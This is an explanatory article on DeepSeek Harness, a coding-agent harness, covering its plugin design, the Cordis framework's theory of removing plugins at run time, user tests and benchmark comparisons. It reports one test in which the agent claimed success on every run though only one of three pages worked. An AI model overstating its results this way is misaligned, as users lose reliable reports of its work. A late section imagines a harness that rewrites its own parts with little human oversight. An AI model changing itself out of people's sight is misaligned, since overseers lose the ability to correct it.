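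DeepSeek Harness can also run hook files written for Claude Code and Codex. Hooks are scripts that users set to run at fixed moments, such as before every shell command. A team that already has these files doesn't need to rewrite them.

### What is open and what can be replaced

| | DeepSeek Harness | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Published, MIT licence | Closed | Command-line program published, Apache 2.0 licence |
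| Changing the agent loop | Replace one entry in a configuration file | Not offered | Edit the source and maintain a separate copy |
| Models | Any provider with a compatible API | Claude, or another model behind an address that accepts Anthropic's format | OpenAI's models, or another provider set in the configuration |

DeepSeek's slogan for the design, "Everything is a plugin", is slightly too strong. noze's *DeepSeek Harness: plugins, core and capability seams* (2026) counts 56 services in the repository's documentation. DeepSeek marks 26 as intended extension points and 29 as core, and puts the agent loop in its own category. The core services include the session log and the register of tools, although developers can choose between two ways of storing the log. Developers can still replace far more than in Claude Code, where Anthropic decides which parts users can reach.

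Most people will never want a different agent loop. Claude Code can run hooks at about 30 points and also supports skills, subagents and plugins, and Varshisth thinks it is quicker to adapt when Anthropic has anticipated the change. DeepSeek's design is more useful to a company that is building its own agent and needs, say, to store every session in its own database or run every command on a remote machine. Codex falls between the two because its published code allows any change, but a company that rewrites the loop has to keep merging OpenAI's updates into its own version.

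The products are more alike in the models they accept than reviewers often suggest. DeepSeek had been publishing instructions for using V4 in Claude Code since the spring, although Fidanov's comparison lists Claude Code as working only with Anthropic's models. Varshisth ran both Claude Code and Codex with V4-Pro. The practical difference is that DeepSeek supports other companies' models as a normal feature. In November, Amplifying's index of coding agents listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the providers available in DeepSeek Harness.

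Some models need manual setup even when the harness supports their provider. The harness guesses the request format from the provider's web address, and uses OpenAI's format if it does not recognize the address. Many providers copy that format imperfectly. Fidanov found that some reject OpenAI's label for standing instructions, or its name for the setting that limits the length of a reply. The user then has to correct the format in a settings file.

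Using models on the user's own computer was also awkward at first. Varshisth mentions a developer who had to write the provider entry himself to use a model he had downloaded with Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama's documentation now describes a launcher that installs the harness if needed and connects it to the chosen model.

### What happened when people tried it

Early impressions were mostly favourable. *Trying the New DeepSeek Harness*, a blog post by someone who had used DeepSeek's models for months in Pi, another plugin-based agent, called the experience "pretty good". On the programmers' forum Hacker News, some readers were interested in the design, while one was tired of plugin systems and lost interest at the slogan. Others couldn't tell whether the harness already supported MCP, the standard for outside tools. It did, so the problem was probably the documentation.

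机器之心 had access before the release and asked the harness, running V4-Flash, for a first-person zombie shooting game. It produced an imperfect but playable one in a little over 30 minutes without help. The outlet then asked for a 3D animation of a well-known Chinese television scene about buying a melon, gave the same prompt to Codex with GPT-5.6, and much preferred DeepSeek's version. 机器之心 gave the harness much of the credit because GPT-5.6 was a far larger model than V4-Flash, but the test doesn't show this, since both the model and the harness differed between the two runs. V4-Flash may have been better at this scene, or the difference may have been luck, since each setup had only one attempt.

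Fidanov's test is more informative, because he used the result and described what broke. He gave V4-Flash a rambling note about wanting an easier way to take notes by voice. The agent had to connect Handy, a speech-to-text program he already used, to his notes folder. It worked for 6 minutes and 23 seconds, made 44 tool calls in 39 steps, and cost three cents. It found a feature in Handy's source code that the settings screen hid on his computer, and used it to send dictated text to a script.

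The first installation had no effect because Handy was still running and overwrote the changed settings eight seconds later. The agent had mentioned this risk in a comment in its installation script, but the script didn't check whether Handy was open. After Fidanov installed it properly, the tool captured his notes, but it also broke ordinary dictation because the setting applied to everything he dictated, which the agent had not warned him about.

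He explained the problem and asked for a second keyboard shortcut. The agent went back to Handy's source code and found a way to tell the two shortcuts apart. This version worked. The second round took seven minutes and cost seven cents, more than twice as much as the first. The caching discount still applied, but each step now included the history of both rounds.

Fidanov had a commercial reason to recommend cheap open-weight models, so his praise for V4-Flash at DeepInfra's prices warrants some caution. His account of the failures is easier to trust because it doesn't help sell tokens. It also shows a limit of the loop in the `label` example, where the project's test for blank names revealed that the model's first repair was incomplete. In Fidanov's case, nobody had written a test to check that ordinary dictation still worked.

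Atlas Cloud, another seller of model access, ran into a similar problem. For its *DeepSeek Harness Review*, the company had the agent build a web page that tracked the International Space Station. It ran the task three times with the same model and different provider settings. The agent reported success every time, but only one page worked without errors. One run took 422 seconds and another took 153. According to Fidanov, Atlas Cloud traced the slow run to the wrong format for the model's reasoning, which would make it a fault in the connection between harness and provider. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the agent wrongly reports success, but they show why a developer should open the page before believing the report.

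The largest of these tests compared six harnesses, all running V4-Pro, on 30 tasks in real accounts with services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub. Varshisth ran it for Composio, which sells the software that connected the agents to those services. Pi completed the most tasks, with 21. DeepSeek Harness and Codex each completed 20, Claude Code completed 19, and the lowest score was 18.

These scores are very little help in judging which harness is best. Ten of the tasks were vaguely worded jobs involving several apps, and agents completed such jobs only twice in 80 attempts across Composio's tests. Even a good harness could therefore hardly score much above 20, and most scored about that.

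The difference in token use was much larger. Claude Code averaged 649,900 tokens per task and DeepSeek Harness 88,562, although Claude Code made fewer tool calls. That comes to about 55,500 tokens per call for Claude Code and 6,200 for DeepSeek Harness. On the 14 tasks that all six harnesses completed, Claude Code cost an average of 7.4 cents and DeepSeek Harness 2.8 cents. Claude Code was slightly faster, taking 263 seconds per finished task, compared with 283 for DeepSeek Harness.

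Some of this gap probably comes from the set-up. DeepSeek Harness was tested five days after the other harnesses and connected directly to DeepSeek, while the others went through an intermediary called OpenRouter. Two of Claude Code's runs also left no record of their token use. 6,200 tokens per call is surprisingly low for a harness that sends the whole conversation at every step, so the two routes may have counted cached text differently. Claude Code was also running a competitor's model, without the caching that Anthropic designed for its own models. The test is good evidence that V4-Pro was cheaper to run in DeepSeek's harness than in Claude Code, but not of what Claude Code costs with Claude.

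## August 2026: how plugins are added and removed while the agent runs

In the `label` example, the agent had the same tools throughout. DeepSeek Harness can also add or remove tools during a session without restarting. To do this, it uses Cordis, an open-source framework that loads, connects and removes plugins. Cordis is older than the harness, but its full theory dates from August 2026, when *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) set out what such a framework has to guarantee. Shi belongs to both Peking University and DeepSeek, Zhang belongs to Peking University, and Cui heads the Harness team.

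Removing a part from a running program takes more than deleting its code. The part may have added menu entries, opened files or started timers, and other parts may be using it. *Software that can unmake itself*, an online explainer of the theory, compares the program to a shared room where someone has to clean up after a departing guest and warn everyone who borrowed the guest's things. Shi and colleagues call the clean-up temporal composability and the handling of dependencies spatial composability.

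### Why most programs restart instead

Their main example of current practice is the code editor VS Code, which runs all its extensions in one shared process. VS Code can add an extension while it's running, but it can't unload a single extension's code. To remove an extension that has already run, it has to restart the process and every other extension in it.

Shi and colleagues examined the 100 most installed extensions on 9 June 2026. 87 contained executable code, so removing them would require the restart. Extensions without code, such as themes and keyboard shortcuts, can be removed at any time. Only 7 of the 100 declared a dependency on an extension that doesn't come with the editor.

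The figure of 87 follows directly from how VS Code works, but the 7 is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the editor's design, which gives extensions a fixed set of places to attach to and no checked way to use one another. An extension that works alone is also easier to install, though, which may be partly why these 100 became popular.

Restarting an agent is more disruptive than restarting an editor's extensions, which few people mind doing now and then. An agent restart discards caches, open connections and half-finished work, and these losses grow with every change.

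### Revertible effects

In Cordis, a plugin that makes a change also supplies the means of undoing it. With the names simplified, a plugin adds a tool like this:

```ts
ctx.effect(() => {
  tools.set("save_note", saveNote);
  return () => tools.delete("save_note");
});
```

`ctx` is the context, the object a plugin uses to reach everything it shares with other plugins. The second line adds the tool. The third returns a function that deletes the tool, and Cordis keeps this function until the plugin unloads. In VS Code, clean-up code is separate from the code that makes the changes, so a programmer can easily add to one and forget the other.

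Shi and colleagues call such a change a revertible effect. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all states the context can be in, and $\gamma$ its current state. A revertible effect is a function $e$ with

$$e:\Gamma\to\Gamma\times(\Gamma\to\Gamma),\qquad e(\gamma)=(\delta,g),\qquad g(\delta)=\gamma$$

It takes the current state $\gamma$ and returns a new state $\delta$ and an inverse $g$, a function that turns $\delta$ back into $\gamma$. In the code above, $\delta$ is the state in which `save_note` is available, and $g$ deletes `save_note`.

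The inverse may depend on the starting state. If a plugin raises a time limit to 60 seconds, its inverse has to restore the previous limit, whether that was 30 seconds or 45. The definition therefore requires $g$ to work only at the state that $e$ produced.

A plugin usually makes several changes, so Cordis combines their inverses into one function $\varphi$, called the accumulator. At first $\varphi$ does nothing. Each effect then replaces the pair $(\gamma,\varphi)$ with $(\delta,\varphi\circ g)$, where $\varphi\circ g$ means "run $g$, then $\varphi$". If $\varphi$ led from $\gamma$ back to the original state $\gamma_0$, the new accumulator leads there from $\delta$:

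$$(\varphi\circ g)(\delta)=\varphi(g(\delta))=\varphi(\gamma)=\gamma_0$$

When the plugin unloads, Cordis runs the accumulator, which undoes the latest change first.

This argument covers one plugin on its own. Suppose plugin A raises the time limit from 30 to 60, and plugin B then raises it from 60 to 90. The user removes A, whose inverse sets the limit to 30 and wipes out B's change. The user then removes B, whose inverse sets the limit back to 60. Both inverses meet the definition, but the limit ends at 60 instead of the original 30.

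Shi and colleagues therefore also require that operations on a shared service commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Changes to a single time limit don't commute. Additions to a table of tools do, provided that every registration gets its own entry and every inverse deletes only that entry. Filters in a chain don't commute, because each filter receives what the earlier ones left. When order matters, the programmer can put the changes in one plugin, which undoes them in reverse order, or make one plugin depend on the other.

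Shi and colleagues count two states as equivalent, written $\simeq$, if no operation available to a plugin can tell them apart. The states before and after can therefore differ in physical details. Freed memory, for example, rarely returns to its old layout.

### Reactive coeffects

An effect is something a plugin does to its surroundings, and a coeffect is something it needs from them. Cordis keeps a table $\sigma$ that links names such as "storage" to the services behind them. The set of names currently in the table is $\mathrm{dom}(\sigma)$. Each plugin declares a set $d$ of names that it needs, and $\sigma\models d$ means that all of them are in the table. When the table changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the change falls into one of three classes for each plugin:

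$$\mathrm{notify}_d(\sigma,\sigma')=\begin{cases}\text{activating} & \text{if } \sigma\not\models d \text{ and } \sigma'\models d\\ \text{deactivating} & \text{if } \sigma\models d \text{ and } \sigma'\not\models d\\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An activating change starts the plugin, and a deactivating change makes Cordis run the plugin's accumulator. Because of these reactive coeffects, the plugin doesn't have to check whether its services still exist.

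The three classes would miss a direct swap from one storage plugin to another, because "storage" is in the table both before and after. So in the complete theory, each running plugin also has a record of which plugins provide the services it uses, and the plugin reloads if a provider changes. Cordis gives every running plugin a number that it never reuses, so a replacement counts as new even if it holds identical data. But if a provider overwrites its own service without withdrawing it first, Cordis does not notify the plugins that use that service.

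### One plugin from loading to removal

As an invented example, a plugin called `notes` lets the model save notes for later. It needs the harness's tool table and a storage service, so $d=\{\text{tools},\text{storage}\}$. Its set-up first opens a notebook in storage, with an inverse that closes the notebook, and then registers the tool `save_note`, with an inverse that removes the tool.

| Event | Class for `notes` | What Cordis does with `notes` | Can the model save notes? |
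|---|---|---|---|
| The user adds `notes`, but there is no storage | Neutral | Leaves it inactive, without an error | No |
| A storage plugin becomes active | Activating | Opens the notebook, then registers `save_note` | Yes |
| The user adds an unrelated weather plugin | Neutral | Nothing | Yes |
| The user switches storage off | Deactivating | Removes `save_note`, then closes the notebook | No |
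| Storage comes back | Activating | Runs both set-up steps again | Yes |
| The user removes `notes` | None, since the table of services is unchanged | Removes `save_note`, closes the notebook and discards the plugin | No |

Losing storage is the difficult case, because `notes` needs storage to close its notebook. Cordis first marks the storage plugin as unloading, which stops other plugins from starting to use it but lets `notes` still reach it. Cordis then removes the tool, so that the model can't save to a closed notebook, and closes the notebook. The storage plugin shuts down its own database connection last. This order helps when someone switches storage off deliberately, but if the database server crashes, the notebook can't be closed properly.

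Storage might also disappear while `notes` is still setting up. Before each step, Cordis checks whether the plugin's services are still the ones it started with. If they aren't, Cordis stops and undoes the steps that `notes` has completed. If a step fails, for instance because another program already has the file open, Cordis also stops and undoes the completed steps, then marks the plugin as failed and leaves the other plugins running. It won't try again until someone changes or re-enables the plugin.

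When storage returns, `notes` restarts from its initial state, so any count of saved notes it kept in an ordinary variable goes back to zero. To preserve the count, the programmer has to keep it in a service that outlives the plugin. The harness keeps the conversation in the session log, so reloading a tool plugin should not affect the conversation.

But after `notes` is removed, the conversation still contains the model's earlier calls to `save_note`, so the model may try to call it again. If the tool descriptions come early in each request, changing them also means that the text after the change no longer matches the provider's cache, so the next request would cost more. Neither problem is a fault in Cordis, since the harness still works correctly for the remaining tools, but both are good reasons not to add and remove tools at every step.

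### What the theorems guarantee

Shi and colleagues prove that these properties still hold when many plugins load and unload at overlapping times.

**Removal is complete.** After `notes` unloads, the shared services are in the state that the other plugins' actions alone would have produced, up to the equivalence $\simeq$. This assumes that every inverse undoes its change, that operations on shared services commute, and that plugins affect shared state only through the context.

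A plugin starts only when all the services it needs are available, and each service stays available until the plugin has finished cleaning up. If a service's provider changes while the plugin is being set up, Cordis undoes the set-up, so a running plugin never mixes set-up steps for the old provider with steps for the new one.

**The system settles.** Cordis never gets stuck halfway, and plugins eventually stop starting and stopping. When its provider changes once, `notes` goes through at most five steps: it leaves service, undoes its changes, starts again, and runs the two steps of its set-up. The proof assumes that no plugins depend on each other in a circle, set-ups have a limited number of steps, plugins don't create new plugins without end, and nobody makes further changes in the meantime.

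Once the system has settled, its state is the same as if it had started fresh with the final set of plugins. This also requires that each plugin provide every service it lists as its own, and that no plugin has failed during set-up, because whether a step fails can depend on the order of events.

Two plugins that need each other would never start. Cordis could detect the circular dependency from their declarations and report it as soon as they load. Shi and colleagues give the example of a web server that uses an access controller to check requests, while the controller uses the server to let people edit the access rules. They divide these into four plugins: a basic server, a basic controller, and two that connect them, one for each direction. This approach always works in principle, but the number of connecting plugins can grow with the square of the number of parts.

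The assumptions about inverses and commuting matter most in practice, because Cordis checks neither. If the third line of the `save_note` code deleted a different tool, Cordis would still store that function and later run it. The proofs are also about a mathematical model. Shi and colleagues match each part of it to a part of the TypeScript code, but they don't prove that the code always behaves like the model.

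### Configuration and live code replacement

Most people who adjust a harness won't write any of this code. They will edit a configuration file, and the Cordis loader will work out which plugins to start, stop or change. An entry for `notes` might read:

```yaml
- id: notes
  url: ./plugins/notes.ts
  config:
    notebook: work
  disabled: false
```

When an entry changes, the loader makes the least disruptive update it can. If the user sets `disabled` to true, it unloads the plugin. If the user changes the notebook under `config`, it passes the new settings to the plugin, which can often apply them without a reload. If the user changes the `url`, the loader rebuilds the entry, because the new address points to different code. A field called `isolate` can give a plugin its own version of a service. With it, two copies of `notes` could both use the "storage" service but have separate databases.

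The loader relies on the theorems. It can make changes in any order because the end state depends only on the final configuration. It can also load all the plugins' code at once, without working out a sequence, because each plugin waits for the services it needs. This saves time when the configuration is large.

DeepSeek Harness uses the same system for its own parts. Its standard configuration file has 451 lines, by noze's count, and the agent loop takes up four of them. A developer can override an existing entry in six ways, including changing its settings, disabling it, and altering which services it receives. Some changes, such as adding Claude Code as a subagent, still needed a restart in August.

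Cordis can also replace code while a developer is editing it. Suppose `notes.ts` imports a file called `format.ts`, and the developer saves a change to `format.ts`:

1. Cordis follows the imports to find every file that the change affects. Some files can't change during a run, and a change to one of those triggers a full restart.
2. It finds the configuration entries that depend on the affected files. Here that is only `notes`.
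3. It sets the old code aside, unloads `notes`, loads the new code and starts the plugin again.

If the new code fails to load, for example because of a missing bracket, Cordis restores and restarts the old version. Code that loads without an error but formats every note wrongly stays in place.

Web development tools such as Webpack and Vite have offered live replacement for years. In these tools, the programmer marks which files can accept an update and can write code to carry data over from the old version. Cordis doesn't need these marks because a plugin already has clear boundaries and its own way to undo what it did. But it doesn't carry the data over, as the count of saved notes showed.

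### Testing "everything is a plugin"

i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable plugin* quotes the claim that there is "no privileged core to patch". But DeepSeek's own documentation marks just over half of the services as core, as noze's count showed.

The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if we separate how DeepSeek built the parts from which parts it expects others to replace. The core services are plugins in the sense that Cordis loads and connects them like any other plugin, so the slogan is almost right about how the software is built. The main exception is Cordis itself, which DeepSeek calls the kernel and which has to be running before it can load anything.

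The slogan's promise to outside developers holds only for the intended extension points and the agent loop. According to Habr, an extension point normally consists of a service definition, code that provides the service and code that uses it. In August the repository already had more than one provider for language model access, which is good evidence that developers can replace that part, but services with only one provider haven't been tested in this way.

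The theory also suggests why replacing a core service is a bigger job. If a developer swaps the table of tools during a session, every plugin that registered a tool has to unload and start again. Cordis would do this in the right order, but the agent would lose its tools in the meantime, so the developer would gain little over a restart.

A replacement also has to behave like the original, but Cordis matches services only by name. If a new version of the storage plugin renames its `write` function, `notes` will still start, because a service named "storage" exists, but it will fail the first time the model saves a note. Two programmers could even use the same name for unrelated services. DeepSeek counted about 35,000 third-party plugins in early November, according to Amplifying, so a clash among them is quite likely. Cordis currently leaves version checks to the package manager, which can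 refuse to install an incompatible combination, but only if programmers number their versions honestly. Shi and colleagues call a full solution an open problem.

DeepSeek's own interfaces were also changing during the developer preview. Rotifer, which makes an add-on for the harness, saw it go through several release candidates and a new numbering scheme within days. Rotifer judged that a plugin written directly against those interfaces would need repairs just as often, so it published a bundle of configuration entries and skill files instead, which depend on much less of DeepSeek's code.

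### Koishi

The best practical evidence for Cordis comes from Koishi, an open-source chatbot framework. Its community has contributed more than 4,000 plugins in four years. Some connect Koishi to messaging services or databases, and others add features for users. According to Koishi's documentation, programmers can disable a plugin during a run with a single call, `dispose()`. An administrator can do the same from a web console, which is a separate Cordis application that runs in the browser.

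Plugins in Koishi depend on one another far more than the popular VS Code extensions do. A plugin that stores birthdays, for example, declares that it needs a database and works with whichever one the administrator has chosen. If the administrator switches databases, only the plugins that use the database restart. Their developers may never have spoken to the database plugin's developer. Shi and colleagues argue that this lets even inexperienced programmers get orderly clean-up without writing a separate uninstall routine.

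Koishi shows that many people can and do build on this design. Shi and colleagues give no count of leftover timers, lost data or plugins with a wrong inverse, so it is unclear how often the clean-up fails. They acknowledge that they studied only one community and one programming language, made no comparison with another architecture, and did not measure how much Cordis slows a program down. Koishi also runs on version 3 of Cordis, while the theory describes version 4, which the harness uses. Version 4 has a redesigned loader and refined rules for effects and services, so Koishi's four years of use are weaker evidence for the harness's loader than for the general idea.

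Shi and colleagues also argue that the design works in other programming languages. *cordis-rs* is a third-party version of Cordis 4 written in Rust. Its developers had to replace several mechanisms that exist only in JavaScript, but kept the automatic starting, stopping and clean-up. This makes the claim more believable, though it doesn't replace evidence from a large application like Koishi.

### What Cordis can't undo

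An inverse can restore only what the system controls. Shi and colleagues distinguish between acquiring a resource and sending data through it. A plugin can reverse opening a network connection by closing it, but that doesn't undo any messages it has already sent, which someone may have read. The same applies to data written to a file that other programs can read.

The system has two partial remedies. It can hold a message back until the action behind it can no longer be undone, or it can compensate afterwards, for instance by refunding a payment, though a refunded customer isn't in quite the same position as one who was never charged. A plugin can run its compensating actions in reverse order, like inverses, but the theorems don't automatically cover them.

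Cordis cannot undo most of what a coding agent does, such as editing files that the developer's other programs also use, running commands and pushing code to servers. If the user removes the plugin that provides the shell, the model loses access to the shell, but the commands it already ran are not reversed. Cordis's guarantees cover the connections between the harness's parts, so the user's project still needs ordinary protection such as version control. CodeWhale's snapshots were a way to protect the project itself.

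Cordis also doesn't protect against hostile plugins. The declared services limit what a well-behaved plugin can reach, but malicious code can bypass them, so Shi and colleagues leave the isolation of untrusted code to an external sandbox.

### A harness that rewrites itself

Besides letting people install plugins, Shi and colleagues describe a future harness that writes and installs changes to its own parts while it works, with little or no human oversight. If every change required a restart, it would keep interrupting its own tasks. A bad change could also disable the program needed to repair it.

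Creator mode, in which the model can write a plugin and test it in memory, is an early step in this direction. Outside developers have also tried the idea in *Harness Like*, which puts Cordis inside the note-taking program Obsidian and lets users build, revise and reload plugins by talking to an agent. In both cases a person asks for the change and can see what happens, which makes the setting much easier than the one in the theory.

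Shi and colleagues leave testing a self-modifying harness to future work. They want to know whether plugins are still removed completely when they change rapidly, and whether dependencies stay in order when the connections between them keep changing.

The assumption that every inverse is correct would be much more likely to fail here. Suppose a model revises a plugin 50 times in a day, and each version starts a timer with JavaScript's `setInterval` instead of going through the context. Cordis has no record of these timers, so all 50 are still running by the evening. A human author might make this mistake once and notice it, but a model working unsupervised would need a test for leftovers after each reload, and the theory doesn't include one.

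Live replacement protects against code that won't load, but not against code that loads and then breaks the agent. The agent loop is a plugin, so the model could install a new loop that starts without an error but never calls the model again. Cordis could still remove the bad loop cleanly, but the agent could no longer trigger the removal. A person or a separate program would have to notice that the agent had stopped responding and restore the old entry.

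## August to November 2026: benchmark scores and how much the harness changes them

Developers can replace almost any part of DeepSeek Harness, including the agent loop, and each replacement can change how many tasks a model completes. A coding benchmark therefore measures a model and a harness together. For example, a good model may fail a task it would otherwise have solved if the harness cuts off a long error message before the line that matters. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a guide to one such benchmark, attributes results to a model and agent together.

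DeepSeek published scores for V4-Pro-0813, the final version of V4-Pro, when it released DeepSeek Harness in August. It reported 87.9 percent on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two outside testers ran the same model in a different harness and got 78.7 and 54.68 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the time each tester allowed, not from DeepSeek Harness.

### What the benchmarks ask of an agent

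Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The tasks include software engineering, security, system administration and training small models. Each comes with an instruction, an isolated computer and a test script. One task, described in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), is to train a model to classify Yelp reviews. The saved model must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach 62 percent accuracy on reviews the agent hasn't seen. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, so it scores zero if the model is too large, however accurate the model is.

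DeepSWE has 113 longer programming tasks that require the agent to resolve a difficult software issue. Version 1.1 appeared in September with the same tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, this version checks the agent's committed changes in an isolated environment, so other changes the agent made to its own machine shouldn't affect the result.

CyberGym tests whether an agent can find security flaws in source code. The agent has to confirm a flaw by triggering an error. For example, if a program reserves room for a 100-character name but never checks the length, the agent might crash it by entering a name of 5,000 characters.

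### DeepSeek's scores in Minimal mode

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro-0813 at the highest reasoning level in Minimal mode, which has only a shell and a file editor. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) reproduces the results. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, April preview | 61.8 | 7.3 | 38.7 |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 76.7 |
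| V4-Pro, April preview | 72.1 | 12.8 | 52.7 |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 83.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 67.5 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 83.1 |

The number of tasks V4-Pro solved rose from about 64 to 78 out of 89 on Terminal-Bench, and from about 14 to 71 out of 113 on DeepSWE.

The notes under the table specify Minimal mode for V4-Pro-0813 but not for the preview, so a change of harness could have contributed to the gains. But it can hardly account for 50 points on DeepSWE, because the internal harness in which DeepSeek tested V4 in April had the same two kinds of tool as Minimal mode. Most of the improvement must have come from the model. The Batch's *GLM-5.3’s Exploits, AI Models and Hardware Speed Up, DeepSeek’s New Agent Harness* reports that the architecture and parameter count stayed the same, and that DeepSeek didn't specify what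 it had changed.

V4-Pro's score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose only from 37.7 to 42.7 percent, while its score on DeepSeek's internal set of difficult coding-agent problems rose from 31.1 to 67.2 percent. The most likely explanation is more training on agent work. That would fit the plan in the May job listings to develop the model and harness together, but one can't tell from the scores whether DeepSeek trained the model inside its own harness.

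The comparison with rivals is less certain, because the notes don't name the harnesses DeepSeek used for the rivals' scores. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have understated those scores, since the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists lower ones for Opus 4.8 (78.9 percent) and Fable 5 (83.1 percent), both in Claude Code. The leaderboard gives margins of error of about two points on each score, so V4-Pro-0813, Kimi K3 and Fable 5 are effectively tied on this benchmark. On DeepSWE, V4-Pro-0813 was still behind the other two.

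One of the CyberGym figures is doubtful. The table for the smaller model, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* reproduces, lists Opus 4.8 at 83.1 percent. The August table gives that score to Fable 5 and lists Opus 4.8 at 78.3 percent.

### One model, three scores

The two outside scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are 9.2 and 33.2 points below DeepSeek's, or about 8 and 30 tasks. Vals AI lists Terminus 2, an open-source harness from the benchmark's makers, for the lower score, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it for the higher one. The Batch reported both scores but described the harness behind the lower one as Vals AI's internal harness.

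| | DeepSeek | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for V4-Pro-0813 | 87.9% | 78.7% | 54.68% |
| Harness | DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | Terminus 2 | Terminus 2 |
| Time limit per task | Not stated | Two hours, or the task's own limit if longer | Follows the benchmark makers' set-up |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | Three, averaged | Three, averaged |

The harness therefore can't explain the 24-point gap between the two outside testers' scores. The reasoning level probably can't either, because Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) lists the maximum level, and The Batch quotes Artificial Analysis' overall results for the model at the same level. Neither tester scored the model by its best attempt, so that doesn't explain the gap either.

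The time limits are a better explanation. Vals AI's set-up presumably uses each task's own limit, which is usually shorter than two hours. A short limit hurts slow models most, and the gap between the two testers does grow with the time a model needs. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* gives the scores of two faster models:

| Model | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI | Gap in points | Average time per task at Vals AI |
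|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 87.27% | 2.6 | 4 min 34 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 85.02% | 6.4 | 8 min 20 s |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 78.7% | 54.68% | 24.0 | 14 min 22 s |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro-0813 beat the smaller V4-Flash-0731 by 5 points. In Vals AI's tests, Flash scored 67.04 percent and beat Pro by 12 points. Flash used 31 percent more tokens per task than Pro in 21 percent less time, so it could take more steps before a deadline.

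This evidence is indirect. A model that is stuck on a task takes longer, so long times can result from failure as well as cause it. Claude Opus 5 averaged 12 minutes 33 seconds at Vals AI and still scored 84.64 percent. The two testers also rented their isolated computers from different companies, and differences in processor speed or memory can affect results. Repeating Vals AI's test with a two-hour limit would show how much the time limit affects scores.

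Terminal-Bench's developers evidently considered these limits a problem. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that wouldn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and leading models rarely or never run out of time.

Vals AI seems to have run the test properly, despite the low score. Its results for three models that also appear on the official leaderboard with Terminus 2 are within three points of the official ones. V4-Pro-0813 also ranked second of 82 models in Vals AI's run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with 96.40 percent. Users who give the model a tight deadline should probably expect results closer to Vals AI's. The August update was also less impressive in that setting, because the April preview had already scored 50.19 percent.

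### How much of the remaining gap belongs to the harness

DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis used different harnesses, so the 9.2-point gap between their scores could be the effect of Minimal mode. One reason to expect V4 to do worse in Terminus 2 is that the harness requires replies in JSON instead of V4's usual tags. V4 may also lose its earlier reasoning if Terminus 2 returns command output as ordinary messages.

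On the official leaderboard, three models scored 3 to 5 points higher in their own company's harness than in Terminus 2, which is not much more than the margins of error. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent in Codex and 78.2 percent in Terminus 2. Fable 5 scored 83.1 percent in Claude Code and 80.4 in Terminus 2, and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9 and 74.6 in the same two harnesses. If DeepSeek's model gained a similar amount from a familiar harness, about half of its 9 points would come from other causes, such as a more generous time limit.

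But Vals AI found the opposite order. It measured GPT-5.5 at 57.30 percent in Codex and 76.40 percent in Terminus 2, and Opus 4.8 also scored slightly lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 26 points higher on the official leaderboard than at Vals AI, so differences in settings or software versions can outweigh the choice of harness.

There is also some evidence that DeepSeek's models don't depend on DeepSeek's harness. 0dev's *Independent Run Replicates DeepSeek V4 Flash's 82.7% Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports a run of V4-Flash-0731 in a harness called Ante. The model scored 82.7 percent over 445 attempts, five per task, matching the score DeepSeek reported. The report is brief and comes from a small website, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Composio's August test, in which V4-Pro did about equally well in all six harnesses.

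So 9 points is a high estimate of what Minimal mode adds to V4-Pro's score, and the true figure may be close to zero. The 33-point gap is even less useful as a measure of the harness, because most of it is the difference between two testers' scores with the same harness, Terminus 2.

### The October preprint

A more direct way to study the harness is to change it while keeping the model fixed. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia described such an experiment on 23 October in *HarnessMinusMinus*.

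The paper's premise is that a harness usually calls the model after every tool result, even when the next action is obvious. In the `label` example, the model edited the function twice and used a separate request after each edit just to call the tests. With the new method, the model can make an edit and, in the same request, store a test command that runs only if the edit succeeds. The harness then runs the tests without calling the model again. This would reduce the example from seven requests to five.

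Jiang and colleagues call a set of stored actions an executable decision graph. The harness may run a stored action $d$ in the current state $s$ only if

$$P(d,s)\cdot G(d,s)\cdot A(d)=1$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the harness returns to the model unless the earlier action $\text{pred}_j$ is finished, the model's chosen check $g_j$ passes, and the command's details $\text{arg}_j$ are already complete. The method saves tokens only if the skipped requests would have used more tokens than writing and checking the stored actions.

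Jiang and colleagues tested their changes on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model writes one function for each problem, and tests check the function's output. They used 66 problems to develop and select the changes and kept the other 98 for the final test.

| 98 HumanEval problems | DeepSeek Harness | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 70 (71.43%) | 84 (85.71%) |
| Tokens per problem | 96,280 | 11,620 |
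| Requests to the model, in total | 954 | 415 |

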